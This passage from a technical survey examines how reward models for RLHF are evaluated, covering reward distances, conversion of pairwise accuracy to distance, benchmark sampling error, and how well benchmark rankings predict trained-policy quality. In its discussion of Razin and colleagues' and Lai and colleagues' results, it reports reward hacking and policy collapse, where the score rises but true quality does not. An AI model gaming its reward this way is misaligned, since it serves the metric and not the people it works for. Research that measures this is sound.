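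*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) added EPIC to the training loss, with a target distance between rewards, to obtain policies that each balance several objectives differently. Measuring the distance between the learned rewards requires samples that weren't used in training.

Close candidates are the hardest to test because their policies may perform equally well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared preference-learning methods whose reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences. The policies trained on those models performed similarly across 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. Such an experiment cannot test whether a reward distance ranks the candidates correctly, because the policies' returns give no clear ranking to compare it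 with.

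## Rankings of reward models for language models

Gleave and colleagues urged researchers to report EPIC distances alongside the returns of trained policies. Developers of language models mostly report accuracy instead. They give a reward model pairs of responses to the same prompt and count how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. They then use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write higher-scoring responses. Under some assumptions, accuracy converts directly into a reward distance, so it has many of the same sampling problems.

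### One prompt, one response

A language-model reward is the one-step case of the rewards discussed so far. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after the response. The potential is zero at the end of the episode, so potential shaping adds only a number that depends on the prompt.

Preference data cannot determine a constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used to train reward models. A reward model may therefore score every answer to one prompt ten points above every answer to another, even though the preference data doesn't support that gap.

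Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0 for two responses to one prompt, and 11 and 10 for two responses to another. A learned reward gives the first pair 0 and 1 and the second pair 10 and 11. It scores the worse response higher both times, yet the Pearson distance between the raw scores is only 0.10, because the difference between the prompts is much larger than the differences within them. Canonicalization subtracts each prompt's mean score, which raises the distance to the correct value of 1.

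This is the same calculation as VAL, since the value of a prompt is the mean score of a fixed policy's responses to it. EPIC would draw the responses independently of the prompts, so it might score a poem as an answer to an algebra question. That would still remove the prompt-only term, but scores of irrelevant responses would affect the distance.

### What a few responses per prompt allow

Subtracting the average score of a prompt's sampled responses exactly removes the term that depends only on the prompt, even with two responses. With k responses, it also multiplies the covariance and both variances by (k − 1)/k, which cancels in the correlation. Two responses per prompt are therefore enough to estimate the distance if the centered scores are pooled across many prompts.

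The averages for both rewards have to come from the same responses. If each reward's average comes from its own four extra responses per prompt, the correlation is multiplied by 4/5, and two identical rewards appear 0.32 apart.

If scores are roughly normal, with the same spread and correlation in every prompt, N prompts with k responses each are about as informative as N(k − 1) independent transitions. At a true distance of 0.38, the standard error from 2,000 responses is 0.010 with two responses per prompt and 0.008 with five. If the reward model's quality varies a lot between prompts, more prompts with fewer responses each are better.

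Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared test sets with more prompts to test sets with more responses per prompt, measuring how well each predicted the quality of trained policies. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt was generally better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of simulated human comparisons, extra responses helped only a little in one setting and did not help significantly in the other.

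### Converting accuracy to distance

With two responses per prompt, the correlation within a single prompt is either 1 or −1, depending on whether the two rewards agree on the order. Accuracy is the share of prompts where they agree. To convert it to a distance, assume that the differences in true and learned reward between two random responses are jointly normal, with a mean of zero and the same correlation ρ for every prompt. Then

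accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and the Pearson distance is sin(π(1 − accuracy)/2).

| Accuracy | ρ | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Wen and colleagues analyze a special case in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise. They relate accuracy to a measure of overoptimization by solving equations numerically, but the arcsine formula gives this relationship directly. Their measure equals ρ², the share of any gain in the learned score that is real on average, which is one half at 75% accuracy.

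The conversion can fail badly when the differences are not normally distributed. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and learned rewards of 0, 9 and 10. Accuracy is 100%, but the distance is 0.42. Benchmark pairs are also rarely random. If a benchmark's builders choose pairs with obvious errors, accuracy will make the reward model look closer to the true reward than it is on ordinary responses. The conversion also does not apply to RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses and guessing gives 25% accuracy.

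### Sampling error on a benchmark

Suppose two reward models have true accuracies of 80% and 82%, which correspond to distances of 0.31 and 0.28. If each model is tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the measured accuracies have standard errors of 1.26 and 1.21 percentage points, and their difference has a standard error of 1.75 points. The worse model then scores higher about 13% of the time.

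Accuracy ignores how much the scores in each pair differ. If the true scores were known, estimating the distance from the same number of pairs would reduce the misranking rate to about 0.6%. Human preferences show only which response is better, so this is possible only when another reward model is used in place of the true reward.

Testing both models on the same pairs also helps, as with the shared batches described earlier. The comparison then depends only on pairs that exactly one model gets right. If the better model alone is right on 6% of pairs and the worse one alone on 4%, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the misranking rate to about 2%. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one model is right on about 31% of pairs, and sharing pairs doesn't help.

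An overall score can be noisy even on a large benchmark if a subject with few prompts counts as much as the others. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts but gives its six subjects equal weight, and one of them, precise instruction following, has only 160. The best model scored 66.3% on that subject, with a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Its overall score of 84.1 has a standard error of about 1.1 points (treating every subject as a simple accuracy), compared with 0.7 if every prompt had equal weight. In the published ranking, the models ranked 8th to 15th are within 1.4 points of each other.

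Wrong human labels make close models harder to separate. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 80% and 82% become measured accuracies of 65% and 66%. With 1,000 separate pairs for each model, the misranking rate rises from 13% to 32%. Converting the measured 65% to a distance would give 0.52 instead of the 0.31 that corresponds to the true 80%.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 16,038 pairs labeled by 6,120 people. The sampling error in a model's accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points, or slightly more if ties are excluded. Athene-RM-70B, a leading reward model, reached 66.6% accuracy, and disagreement among the labelers probably explains some of its errors.

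Random label errors do not change the ranking of reward models in a large enough sample, but shared biases can. If voters favor a certain style regardless of content, a reward model with the same bias scores higher than it should.

### Benchmark order and the quality of trained policies

The direct way to test a benchmark is to train a policy with each of several reward models and check whether the reward models that score better produce better policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. A separate reward model served as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They saw similar trends with a different dataset, a different stand-in for the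 true reward, and a GPT model as the judge.

Wen and colleagues had found a stronger relationship between accuracy and policy quality. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, each with a different share of labels flipped, and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It was 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps training the policy on newly written responses. These reward models differed mainly in the amount of random label noise, which accuracy measures well. Shang and colleagues' models probably differed in more ways, which may explain the weaker correlation. Wen and colleagues' 90 pairings also share ten models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent tests.

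Frick and colleagues used real human judgments to compare language models trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each labeled responses to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons between language models, then cast 12,190 votes. The DPO-trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, and the original model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters. Accuracy on the human-preference benchmark was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of about 0.77, while scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

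Malik and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with PPO. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy that had generated the 16 samples. This table shows the range of average scores in each group. The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

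| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model or prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The published scores for these 17 models imply a rank correlation of 0.79 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 performance, and of −0.04 between RewardBench 2 and PPO performance. Within the first group, the correlation with PPO performance is −0.33, but those nine policies differ by only 1.2 points, so their order may be mostly chance. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy's best checkpoint over several training settings, which hides any later decline. The benchmark can identify very poor reward models for PPO, but it gives little information about the order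 of the good ones.

### Too few reward models

More preference pairs make the estimate of each reward model's accuracy more precise, but the precision of the estimated correlation between accuracy and policy quality also depends on the number of reward models. With nine models, as in Frick and colleagues' experiment, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of metrics and subjects, so selecting the best predictor probably inflated its correlation.

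Some recent benchmark papers claim an advantage over older benchmarks on similarly little evidence. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling dialogue, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, match a sample of nine reward models, which is too small to establish which benchmark predicts better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO, while two other benchmarks reach at most 0.14. All the published values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests a sample of six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

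Reward models with similar accuracy can have very different effects on training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. When RRM-32B chose the right response on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, its reasoning failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

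Lai and colleagues report correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and policy quality, which are low mostly because of one collapse, with RRM-32B. Their main table of policy results leaves out RRM-32B, and for the six reward models it includes, the correlations are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 on the three benchmarks. The collapse is a serious failure that accuracy did not predict, but it does not show that accuracy is generally uninformative.

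### Responses that change during training

A benchmark compares rewards on a fixed set of responses, often written by other language models. In RLHF, the relevant responses are the policy's own, and they change during training, so benchmarks have the same coverage problem.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on different mixes of preference pairs. Some pairs came from the policy that the reward models would later be used to train, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows each model's accuracy on both kinds of response, with the distance implied by the arcsine formula in brackets. The last column shows the variance of each model's scores across the policy's responses to the same prompt, after putting all the models on a common scale.

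| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% (0.51) | 63.0% (0.55) | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% (0.51) | 73.2% (0.41) | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% (0.54) | 75.8% (0.37) | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% (0.57) | 75.4% (0.38) | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% (0.60) | 76.2% (0.37) | 0.31 |

Ranking the models by accuracy on UltraFeedback gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy on the policy's responses. Training with models that were accurate only on UltraFeedback produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises but true quality does not. However, ranking the five models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's responses, so these results cannot establish which of the two was responsible.

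Testing reward models on responses from the starting policy does not always make the test much more predictive. When Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench responses with ones from that policy, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. For PPO, the most predictive pairs combined a high-ranking response with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy toward high-scoring responses. A test on the starting policy's typical responses contains few high-scoring ones.

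The RewardBench 2 experiment also suggests that the problem can arise during training. The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct were the best of all 17 at choosing among the starting policy's responses, but the policies trained on them with PPO were among the worst. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's starting point and the policy's, but the experiment does not show how the mismatch harms the policies.

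The ranking of reward models can depend on when policy training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a specially trained judge with an off-the-shelf one, both 4-billion-parameter models that reasoned before answering. The policy trained with the special judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy trained with the special judge stayed ahead throughout. In a separate test of checkpoints from the judge's training, the most accurate checkpoint did not necessarily produce the best policy.

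### When accuracy is the wrong quantity

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses doesn't guarantee fast training. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher.

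To test this, they took the true reward and shrank the differences between responses while keeping their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across this model and the five in the table, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The researchers acknowledge that including a model built to be accurate but slow lowers the correlation with accuracy. Six models is also a small sample.

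A reward distance can also miss differences in scale that affect training. Multiplying every reward difference within a prompt by 0.1 changes neither the Pearson distance nor the optimal policy, but a training run of limited length may not get close to that policy. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for it. This helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than RLHF results.

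The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained, so no single leaderboard order can be right for every policy.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In a simplified setting where the policy stores a number called a logit for each response, Shang and colleagues show that training changes a response's logit at a rate proportional to its probability times how far its score is above the prompt's mean. A response's probability depends on how its logit compares with all the others. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The mediocre response's logit initially rises about 89 times as fast as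 the best one's, so the best response can become less likely even though its score is above the mean. The policy can concentrate on the mediocre response and then take a very long time to move away from it. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this, so its mistake speeds up training.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried a modified accuracy that ignores ranking errors when all the rejected responses score below the mean for the prompt, since training rarely makes such responses more likely. This measure usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with policy quality was still below 0.4.

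Reward models can also be compared directly by their centered scores. *PoEM* (2026) predicts the result of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. The target was a reward model with a RewardBench 2 score of 84.1. Among five smaller models from the same family, the best explained 84% of the target's variance within prompts. Among nine models from other groups, the best explained 43%. If these figures are squared correlations, the distances are 0.20 and 0.41. Combining the policies trained on the same-family models recovered the whole reward gain, while combining those trained on the other nine recovered 60%. The same-family models also had higher benchmark scores (61 to 76, against 26 to 58 for the four of the other nine with published scores), so the experiment does not show that distance predicts training results better than accuracy does.
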